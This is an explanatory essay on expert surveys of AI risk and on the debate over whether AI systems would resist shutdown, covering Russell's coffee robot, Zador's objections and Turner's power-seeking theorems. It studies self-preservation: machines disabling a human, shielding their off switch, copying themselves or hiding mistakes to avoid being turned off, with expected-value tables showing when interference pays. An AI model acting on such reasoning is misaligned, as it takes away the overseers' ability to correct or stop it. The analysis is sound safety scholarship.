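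*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes two repeats of the survey, in 2022 and in October 2023. The second had 2,778 participants, all researchers from six conferences and journals. The date for even odds barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout.

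Other opinions changed, mostly toward Russell's view. The share of respondents who put his problem in one of the top two categories of importance rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, and the share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% to 70%. Respondents still did not think it was more valuable to work on Russell's problem immediately than on other problems in AI.

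The sceptics could find support in the same survey. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. When Grace's team asked how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Ng and LeCun had made that complaint for years. Evidently many researchers thought the public was confused about AI but also saw a small chance that AI would end in disaster.

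In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts to find out why they disagreed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The respondents fell into two loose camps. One saw AI as a tool that humans could always turn off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Forty-two per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements, so even this small sample does not divide neatly into people who dismiss the risk, as Ng did, and people who worry about it, as Russell did.

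Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the theory of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would share some instrumental goals. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help, but people may know little about them because they already find the danger implausible and have little reason to read about it. The sample is also small, and most of its safety researchers, roughly ten people, came through a fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated.

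| Survey | Replies | When? | How dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013, most-cited group | 29 of 100 | Even odds by 2050 of machines that can do most jobs | Average of 8% for existential catastrophe |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 | 92.5% said superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never come | No question |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | Even odds by 2061 of machines better at every task | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
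| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Even odds by 2060, same definition | Median of 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Even odds by 2047, same definition | Median of 5% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 of 1,090 | 42% said AGI was too far away to worry about | 77% said researchers should be concerned; no probabilities |

### How much the wording matters

The dates in the table are less reliable than they look, because they depend heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023 Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Even on the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years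 away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

Estimates of small probabilities are probably worse. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked members of the public to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. When the researchers supplied the odds of other unlikely events for comparison, the estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers are similarly suggestible, some of the 5% answers may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". However, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk, and so had more practice with such numbers, gave higher estimates, which is some evidence against this.

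An open-ended question gives a very different impression. Ananya Karanam and colleagues at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named a threat to human existence, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more often. Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype, and it would correct anyone who believed that researchers worry mostly about extinction. But it does not contradict the 5% median, because someone can think there is a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry more about fake videos at the next election.

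### Who answers

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had been on the panel with Etzioni in Phoenix, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American*, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey gave no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. Other critics pointed to its funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat.

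Dietterich was right that respondents had to assume such machines would exist when answering several questions, including the one about the machines' overall effect on humanity. But Grace's group also asked directly, without that assumption, about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answers to the three versions of this question were 5% or 10%, so the assumption did not create the result. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because people who imagine different disasters, or none in particular, are not estimating the same thing.

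Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that people with time to answer such emails tend to be junior. Seniority made little difference to estimates of disaster in Grace's data, which eases the second concern somewhat. Only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists did not dominate the responses. Still, no analysis can fully correct for the 85% of invited people who did not answer.

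Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme example. It reports the opinions of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers who answered a very similar question in the 2023 survey.

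### What the surveys can settle

Etzioni's article made a claim about expert opinion, which surveys can settle. He was right that most experts in 2016 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and Grace's much larger survey supports him. But his claim that few of them saw a threat was wrong, unless a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction is too small to count as one.

The surveys can't settle how large the risk is. Averages also hide how little the experts agree. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. Ng's figure is five million times smaller. At least one of these well-informed people is badly wrong, and a median between their estimates would not show which. AI Impacts also noticed that the dates forecast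 in the 2016 survey varied enormously, yet more than half the respondents guessed that they did not disagree much with the typical researcher.

Knowing about AI does not make experts good at forecasting it either. Conitzer observed in 2016 that most AI researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until it suddenly succeeded. Some of the forecasts in the 2016 survey can now be checked, and the errors include both dates that were too early and dates that were too late.

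Respondents gave even odds that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 34 years, or around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. Respondents also expected machines to be routinely proving theorems fit for the top journals in about 2059. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The survey also required the machine to think up its own theorems, and OpenAI had supplied the problems, so the manuscripts might not strictly meet the survey's definition, but the 2059 forecast still looks decades too late.

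Physical work progressed more slowly than forecast. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that by about 2022 a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, but no such robot existed that year. Grace's team compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the surveys and found that 15 had moved later since 2016. The 2023 respondents also got the order of events wrong, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics.

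*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI's models solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, the following year.

None of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years. They were right, since in March 2026 no machine was much smarter than the best people in practically every field. This doesn't show which of the poll's other answers is right, because the 25-year mark is not until 2041.

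These results are a reason to be cautious about the risk estimates too, since they come from the same people, but they do not show whether those estimates are too high or too low. A forecaster who expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred may have been too relaxed about AI in general, or may have misjudged only mathematics.

### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Etzioni returned to MIT Technology Review with a better idea than polling, which was to look for signs that superintelligence was close. He called these signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…”* (2020), a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the whole article.

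Etzioni ruled out success at games such as Go, because he thought the human designers had done most of the work. He also ruled out the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence and the warning would come too late. That left four canaries:

- a program that works out for itself what it needs to learn and how, as a person does who decides to learn to drive
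- cars that drive themselves as well as people do
- AI doctors that can interview patients, deal with complications and consult colleagues
- a machine that can hold a substantial conversation on a rich topic

As an example of the last, he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer. He wrote that a machine that cannot tell whether "it" means the trophy or the bag is hardly ready to take over the world.

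This was an advance on the poll, because anybody can watch for these things. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, later developed a method for drawing such early warning signs from groups of experts. The weak part of Etzioni's article was his claim that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and to decide what AI must never do. He gave no estimate of how long either would take. The LessWrong reply raised the same objection Russell had made with his asteroid analogy, that the preparation might take many years.

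Etzioni also compared preparing for very unlikely disasters to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Neither Russell nor anyone who puts the risk at 5% needs an infinite penalty to justify preparing, though Etzioni was right that such a penalty can justify almost anything. The LessWrong reply included the example of seatbelts, which people wear to protect themselves against much less likely harms.

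Nearly seven years later, AI has plainly reached the conversation milestone that Etzioni called a canary. Any current chatbot can answer the question about the trophy and the bag and then carry on a conversation about it. AI has also passed one form of the Turing test, which Etzioni thought would come too late to be useful. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. Few people concluded that human-level AI had arrived, so Etzioni seems to have overrated the test.

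The warning sign for self-driving cars has at least nearly appeared. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, and a 2025 study by its own staff, covering 56.7 million miles, found that its cars had far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Unlike human drivers, though, the cars can only drive in areas the company has prepared for. AI doctors are further behind. In 2025 Tao Tu and colleagues at Google reported that their system AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors in typed consultations, but the patients were actors and the system had no colleagues to consult.

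Etzioni put the self-directed learner first on his list of warning signs, and wrote that AI was nowhere near achieving it. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposed machine-learning questions, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. Reviewers scored one of its papers high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop, though people had chosen the general topic and picked which papers to submit. The system did much of what Etzioni described, but it did not yet decide for its own reasons to learn something.

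A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *new article from oren etzioni* (2020), argued in Etzioni's favour that nobody could put driverless cars and AI doctors into general use without first solving some limited safety problems. Waymo's record supports this for cars. Chatbots did not have to meet that requirement, and they were the first of Etzioni's "canaries", or warning signs of advanced AI, to appear.

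Etzioni had written that Ng's comparison with Mars was "entirely correct" until the canaries started dying. By that rule, the comparison stopped being entirely correct around the end of 2022, when chatbots learned to hold a conversation. Etzioni did not become alarmed, and in June 2023 he told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of existential risk. He spent 2024 running TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that helped journalists detect faked political images and recordings. In 2025 he helped found Vercept, a company building AI agents that operate computers for their users.

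## Would a machine try to preserve itself?

Etzioni's warning signs concerned when advanced AI might arrive. In their September 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and Zador made an argument that did not depend on the timing.

### The argument from evolution

Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals have a drive to survive because natural selection favoured the ones that had it.
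2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. Intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal well. It provides the means and does not supply the goal.
4. Therefore an AI system will not try to survive, or to dominate people, unless people build that goal into it.

LeCun and Zador thought people connect intelligence with domination because cleverness helped our often violent primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. But the two researchers argued that intelligence doesn't itself create a desire to dominate, just as horns help an animal fight without making it want to.

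LeCun and Zador looked to other intelligent animals for evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear ranking or ruling matriarch. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and although males sometimes fight over females, the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and added that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

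The elephants do support the claim that intelligence and an interest in rank are separate. Shermin de Silva and colleagues added to the evidence in 2017, when they reported that female African savannah elephants have a much clearer order of rank than female Asian elephants, though nobody thinks the African species is much more intelligent. The comparison gives less support to the testosterone theory, since both groups are female.

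However, these examples are about rank within a species, and the essay's conclusion also covers survival. An elephant with no interest in rank still runs from a fire. Animals can also suffer badly because of a cleverer species that has no wish to dominate them. In Borneo, for example, companies clear the forest where orangutans live because they want the land for palm oil. Russell made a similar point at the start of his 2016 article in Scientific American, writing that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now regret it.

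The central point, which LeCun had been making since about 2015, was that AI systems need not have an instinct for self-preservation. In an interview in Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said it was a common misconception that AI systems won't have emotions. He thought they probably would, because he defined emotions as the effect of basic drives and of anticipating rewards. But he said it was also a misconception that their emotions would be like ours. He saw no reason for them to have "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc.", and said that engineers could build in altruism instead. He made the same argument in the remark to the BBC about human drives that provoked Russell's outburst in Vanity Fair.

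The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument, which Russell quoted in October 2019. Pinker wrote that frightening stories about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why so few people imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to take over.

### A robot that fetches coffee

Russell accepted all of LeCun and Zador's premises but rejected their conclusion. He had written in 2016 that a machine's drive to preserve itself was "not innate" and that nobody had put it there. He also agreed that intelligence does not give a machine its goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Russell wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

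He could do so consistently because a machine can also have instrumental goals, as the cleaning robot did when it recharged its battery. People have them too. They apply for passports because they want to travel abroad, not because evolution gave them a desire for passports. Similarly, Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In his 2019 article, Russell answered both LeCun and Pinker by writing that a machine would have such subgoals whatever objective people gave it, and "regardless of its gender".

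LeCun and Zador's conclusion also depended on the premise that goals come only from evolution or from a designer. They did not defend this premise in their essay, and the passport example shows that it is false.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out this reasoning before Russell did, in the paper "The Basic AI Drives", which he presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of the presentation, used the example of a chess robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it is built from neural networks or anything else. A chess robot can't play chess if somebody unplugs it, so it would try to prevent that. He predicted that it would also copy itself onto other computers and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

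Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, defined drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, so a drive in his sense is weaker than an instinct. In his example, a chess robot becomes a killer because nothing in its objective counts against murder. He also allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

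Omohundro had heard LeCun and Zador's objection before they published it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that critics kept telling him his idea "only applies to evolved systems". He replied that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies.

Omohundro's paper also made a more ambitious claim, that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would turn itself into a consistent maximiser because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would keep paying to move and never end up better off. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws. This prediction may be wrong, but Russell's argument doesn't need it, because he could begin with machines that people already build to maximise a fixed objective.

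*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, raises a good objection to the chess example. A chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. The program only compares moves on a board, and none of those moves can stop someone from unplugging it. That is why chess programs that easily beat the world champion have never resisted being switched off. Omohundro's and Russell's reasoning applies only to a machine that can represent its own shutdown and can act to make it less likely.

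### The coffee robot in numbers

In a Facebook debate recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell turned his example into a Markov decision process. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot would necessarily press the button, without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

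In an invented example, the coffee is worth 1, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a 5% chance that the human will switch the robot off on the way.

- If the robot carries on, it can expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.
- If it presses the button first, it can expect 1, provided that the button always works and costs nothing to press.

Pressing the button raises the machine's expected reward by 0.05. If the chance of shutdown were one in a million, pressing would raise it by only a millionth, but a machine that maximises its expected reward would still press, even with no fear of death.

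Zador asked, "who says that's an optimal solution?" He argued that killing people would be risky for a robot unless it was omnipotent, because other people would retaliate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that pressing the button leads someone to destroy the robot before it reaches the coffee. Pressing the button then has an expected value of only 0.90, and the best plan is to leave the human alone.

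More generally, let *p* be the chance that somebody stops the robot if it carries on. Let *r* be the chance that interfering gets it stopped, and *c* any other loss from interfering, measured in cups of coffee. Carrying on is worth 1 − *p*, and interfering is worth 1 − *r* − *c*, so the robot interferes only when *r* + *c* is less than *p*.

| Case | Chance of shutdown if it carries on | Risk from interfering | Carrying on is worth | Interfering is worth | Best plan |
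|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's example | 5% | none | 0.95 | 1.00 | Interfere |
| With Zador's retaliation | 5% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Leave the human alone |
| A robot that is harder to punish | 5% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.98 | Interfere |
| A human who trusts it less | 15% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | Interfere |

By this rule, Russell's phrase "however small" is correct only if interfering has no drawbacks and is certain to work. He had defined his example that way, and he was annoyed with Zador for changing the problem. He compared the objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. But in the real world nearly every action has some drawback, if only a little lost time or a small chance of failure, so some risks of shutdown are too small to be worth acting on. Russell had also made the claim about real robots, telling Vanity Fair that "any risk to the coffee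 has to be countered". This is false whenever countering the risk would do more harm to the robot's goal than ignoring it.

Russell's example still refuted LeCun's claim that machines would have no motive to preserve themselves unless people built one in, since a single counterexample was enough. But it couldn't show how often the motive would arise, or how often it would be strong enough to matter. Zador illustrated this objection with arithmetic. He wrote that 642 and −638 solve the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 4, but are not "a particularly natural or likely or good solution". Mathematicians later tried to use general theorems to settle how common such solutions are.

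Zador's point about retaliation is correct, and it probably applies to any robot that people could build soon. But the risk of retaliation offers only limited protection. The robots in the table's first two rows both do whatever gives them the best chance of fetching the coffee, and only the second spares the human. If the second robot became powerful enough to reduce the risk of retaliation from 10% to 2%, it would no longer spare the human. The last row shows a different problem. When people become suspicious of a machine, they are more likely to switch it off, which gives it a stronger reason to interfere.

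Zador suggested keeping the risk of retaliation high with "protector robots", which would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots and whose only objective would be to prevent other robots from killing people. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would be armed and might have faulty objectives too. The coffee argument also applies to the protectors, because a protector can't protect anyone once it is switched off.

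### A force field round the off switch

Zador then considered a robot so powerful that nobody could retaliate. He wrote that it would have an infinite number of other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

Suppose the force field carries a penalty of 0.01 for the robot and provokes nobody. It is then worth 0.99, more than carrying on (0.95) or attacking with a 10% risk of retaliation (0.90). Zador therefore has a point against the more lurid predictions, including Russell's 2016 remark about a robot "exterminating anyone who might interfere". But if killing carried no penalty or risk, it would be worth 1, more than the force field, so even this argument depends on violence having some downside for the robot.

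With the force field in place, everyone is alive but nobody can switch the machine off, which was what worried Russell most. He replied that a robot that could prevent people from switching it off was "also one of the things we are trying to avoid". If the robot only fetched coffee, that might be just a nuisance. But if a machine ran a country's electricity supply and had the wrong objective, people would have to live with whatever it did.

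The force field also affects how to apply the rule about risk and cost, because the cost that counts is that of the easiest method that works. The retaliation Zador described is mainly a response to violence. A machine that quietly copied itself to another computer, as Omohundro expected his chess robot to do, might provoke nobody because nobody would notice. Other easy methods are harmless, such as working faster or doing the job so well that no one wants to switch the robot off. But the robot could also avoid being switched off by hiding its mistakes.

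### How long the motive lasts, and how strong it is

LeCun had a different reply to the coffee example. "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears", he wrote, and then you can turn it off. That is true in Russell's example, because the robot has no more reward to lose after delivery. But it is little help to anyone who tries to switch the robot off before then, and many useful jobs have no endpoint. Elliot Olds, whose comment had started the argument, gave the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible in the stock market.

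Longer jobs also weaken Zador's objection. Suppose the robot must bring one cup every morning for 100 mornings, and each morning there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off for good. If it leaves people alone, it will deliver about 19 cups on average. If it removes the threat at the start, with the same 10% risk of retaliation as before, it will average 90, because it risks retaliation only once instead of risking shutdown every morning. With these figures, interfering is the better plan for any job that lasts at least four mornings.

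LeCun evidently saw that finite tasks were the easy case, because he added that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. Giving machines short tasks with a definite end is a sensible precaution, but not a complete one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine told to make exactly a million paper clips. It could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep checking forever. A coffee robot that maximised the probability that the coffee had arrived could have the same problem.

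Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* gives a later version of LeCun's position. It holds that instrumental convergence relies too heavily on an analogy with living things, and that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control. The first objection fails because the coffee calculation doesn't mention living things or depend on any resemblance to them. The second is stronger, since a robot told to fetch coffee unless somebody says stop might well have no reason to resist. But Russell's complaint was about the standard model. He never claimed that a properly designed machine would resist, and he spent years trying to design one that would not.

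LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". If they were strong, he said, orangutans would have an urge to dominate, and they show none.

In a Markov decision process, an instrumental goal is exactly as strong as the extra reward it brings, so its strength depends on the task. Removing a harmless human is worth 0.05 of a cup to the robot with one cup to fetch, but removing the human is worth 71 cups to the robot with 100 mornings ahead of it, even after allowing for retaliation. The orangutans don't support LeCun's argument either. An ape that mostly looks for food alone would gain little from ruling over other apes, so Russell's reasoning also implies that it would not try.

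LeCun himself relied on instrumental goals being strong. Later in the thread, he said that societies control people through laws, which create instrumental goals such as "don't steal" in people who want to avoid punishment. He thought this worked fairly well, even for corporations and governments. Laws could not control anyone this way if instrumental goals were weak. He added that machines would be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

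His distinction still has some use. An instrumental goal goes away when the reason for it does, whereas an instinct can persist without a purpose, as when someone jumps back from a spider they know is harmless. A robot whose only objective is that the coffee arrives has little reason to guard its off switch if a second robot is standing by to fetch the coffee. Designers can take advantage of that, but an instinct would be much harder to remove.

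### Learning from creatures that did evolve

LeCun and Zador's premise that AI did not go through natural selection is less reassuring now than it was in 2019. Today's language models first learn by predicting text written by people, who had survival instincts. Those people also wrote many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which LeCun and Zador mention in their essay. A model could learn to resist shutdown by imitation, without natural selection and without working out that shutdown would interfere with its task. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do resist. Neither side raised this possibility in the Facebook thread.

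*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that competing companies and armies would keep the systems that did best, and that over time this form of selection would favour selfish ones. This is speculative, but part of the mechanism is familiar from business, where products that customers find hard to give up tend to stay in use.

The evolution argument also overlooks that natural selection gave many animals parental care and a reluctance to hurt their companions, as well as aggression. A machine that did not evolve would inherit none of these traits. LeCun answered that engineers could build altruism in. That may be possible, but if engineers have to add altruism, the absence of evolution does not by itself make a machine safe.

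### What Zador has said since

Zador has become increasingly interested in that second inheritance. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, he named alignment as one of three large questions on which biology might help AI, and called it "in some sense, the most fundamental". By alignment he meant mainly the problem of balancing many objectives at once. A hungry animal, for example, looks for food but stops when a predator appears. Engineers usually give each objective a weight and add them up, which Zador called "very impoverished" and "brittle". This criticism is surprising because Zador had sided with LeCun in 2019, and LeCun's main safeguard was to add terms to the objective. Zador admitted that nobody knows how brains do it better.

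In the same interview, he said that most humans care a great deal about survival but that evolution can weaken that concern, as in ants, which readily sacrifice themselves for the colony. He would still want a robot to avoid "randomly walking into a lava pit".

LeCun and Zador had concluded in their 2019 essay that machines would not try to survive unless people built in the desire. The lava pit is a problem for that argument because it gave Zador an ordinary reason to build in some of that desire, since robots are expensive. The essay quoted Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people. Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two laws. Russell could accept a machine with its priorities in that order. It is harder to ensure that a very capable machine would keep to that order in a new situation, and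 Zador said in 2024 that we might need "something richer" than Asimov's laws.

That same month Zador co-wrote a research plan with Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* said that the need for safe AI had become more pressing as systems grew more powerful. In a short statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), Zador pointed out that social animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and that humans have used those instincts to domesticate some of these animals. He suggested that AI researchers could take inspiration from this. The idea is appealing, but the people who domesticated wolves started with animals that already had social instincts, and they could get rid of the aggressive ones.

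Zador did not withdraw the evolution argument in any of these statements, or say that he now shared Russell's fear of losing control. He had already told Bengio in the 2019 thread that alignment was important and unsolved. But he had also called "killer robots" a distraction from more serious issues, and he now lists making AI "safer, better aligned, and more energy efficient" among his laboratory's aims.

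## How far the self-preservation argument reaches, in theorems and in tests

Russell's coffee robot example showed that a machine could have a reason to stay switched on without having a survival instinct. Zador's best reply was that a single example doesn't show how often this would happen, and in 2019 nobody on either side could say how often it would. Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was already working on the question.

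### Counting goals

Turner kept the machine's surroundings fixed, varied its goal, and counted how many goals gave it a reason to avoid shutdown. As an invented example, suppose a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently into one of three jobs: sorting parcels, watering plants or playing chess. Its reward function (the rule that sets how much reward each state earns) assigns 3, 2, 1 and 0 points a day to the four outcomes in some order. The machine chooses whichever outcome earns the most.

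There are 24 ways to assign the four scores. Shutdown gets the top score in six of them and one of the jobs gets it in the other 18, so three-quarters of these reward functions give the machine a reason to stay on, even though none of them rewards survival itself. With nine jobs the share would be 90%, and with 99 jobs it would be 99%.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, revised for a conference in 2021). They took an arbitrary reward function and considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states of a Markov decision process. If shutdown is a state that the machine can never leave, and it could settle in another state instead, then avoiding shutdown is the best plan for at least half of the shuffled versions. That is all they mean by "most reward functions", and it is a weaker claim than the three-quarters in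 the example, though they thought the tendency was probably stronger in more complex environments.

They also defined power as the reward a machine can expect to earn from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If the score for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down can expect ½, because only one outcome is left. A machine that can still choose between two outcomes can expect ⅔, and one with three can expect ¾. Power in this sense means having options, so a machine could have a lot of it without controlling anybody.

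One of the team's examples is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. Suppose going left means immediate death, while going right lets the game continue and leads to thousands of possible situations. For most reward functions, the best plan is to avoid going left, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

The theorem covers only machines that find the best possible plan in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the machine maximizes its average reward over the very long run. A machine that maximized only the reward from its next move would gain nothing by keeping later options open, which gives some support to LeCun's view that short tasks are safer.

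Even so, the result answers part of Zador's objection. He had said that pressing the button was a possible solution but not a likely one, whereas avoiding shutdown is the usual solution in the environments the theorem covers. But Zador's main point was that killing people would rarely be the best way to stay on. The theorem doesn't contradict that, because it doesn't distinguish between a machine that attacks its owners and one that puts a force field round its switch. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted machines would gather resources at other agents' expense, but added that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why that would happen.

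### Turner's verdict on the 2019 debate

Turner spent the summer of 2019 in Berkeley looking for a proof, and had not finished when LeCun and Zador's essay appeared on 26 September. He later reviewed the Facebook thread and called the debate deeply confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and he thought LeCun and Zador sometimes had a point, especially when they asked why an objective that people choose should reward seeking power. But he thought both sides should have been arguing about a probability, because whether a machine would seek power depends on the environment it acts in and on how likely it is to have each possible goal.

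That is a fair criticism of Russell, who described one environment and one goal and then talked about machines in general. It is slightly unfair to Zador, who added retaliation to the environment and asked whether pressing the button was a likely solution. That was roughly the right question, but he had no way to count the solutions.

Turner has since become more cautious about his result. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, notes his later argument that trained systems do not optimise reward. During training, the reward determines how the computer adjusts the network, but the finished system may not represent the reward, let alone try to maximise it. LeCun had said something similar about finished systems in 2019. If they are right, we may learn little about a chatbot from a theorem about machines that maximise reward perfectly.

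In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli considered a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn and ones that choose at random. They found that a decision-maker tends to seek power if somebody could redirect it to many different goals by changing its settings, even if its decisions aren't optimal.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár assumed that a trained machine is equally likely to end up with any reward function that works well in the situations it was trained on. In a new situation, each of these reward functions that favours shutdown then has an equally likely counterpart that favours staying on, and the number of such counterparts grows with the number of states the machine can reach by staying on.

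### Random goals and chosen goals

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, started from similar assumptions and reached a much less worrying conclusion. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proved that in a single choice between two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either, so she is as likely to prefer shutting down as protecting herself.

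The result follows because Gallow draws the desires without favouring any outcome, so any desires that make one option better have equally likely counterparts that make the other better. It is also easy to think of goals that self-defence or extra resources would not serve. A Sia who loves calculating the digits of pi might hate to take a break to defend herself. One who wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

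But the argument holds that staying on is useful because of what the machine can do afterwards, and a one-off choice leaves that out. When Gallow considers choices made in sequence, he does find a bias towards options that leave more choices open later, along with a bias towards keeping one's present desires. If shutting down ends all of Sia's choices and staying on doesn't, the first bias favours staying on, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

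Gallow argues that a bias towards keeping choices open is not a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. For example, he says that disempowering people could close off options by leaving Sia with fewer agents to deal with. He concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to disaster.

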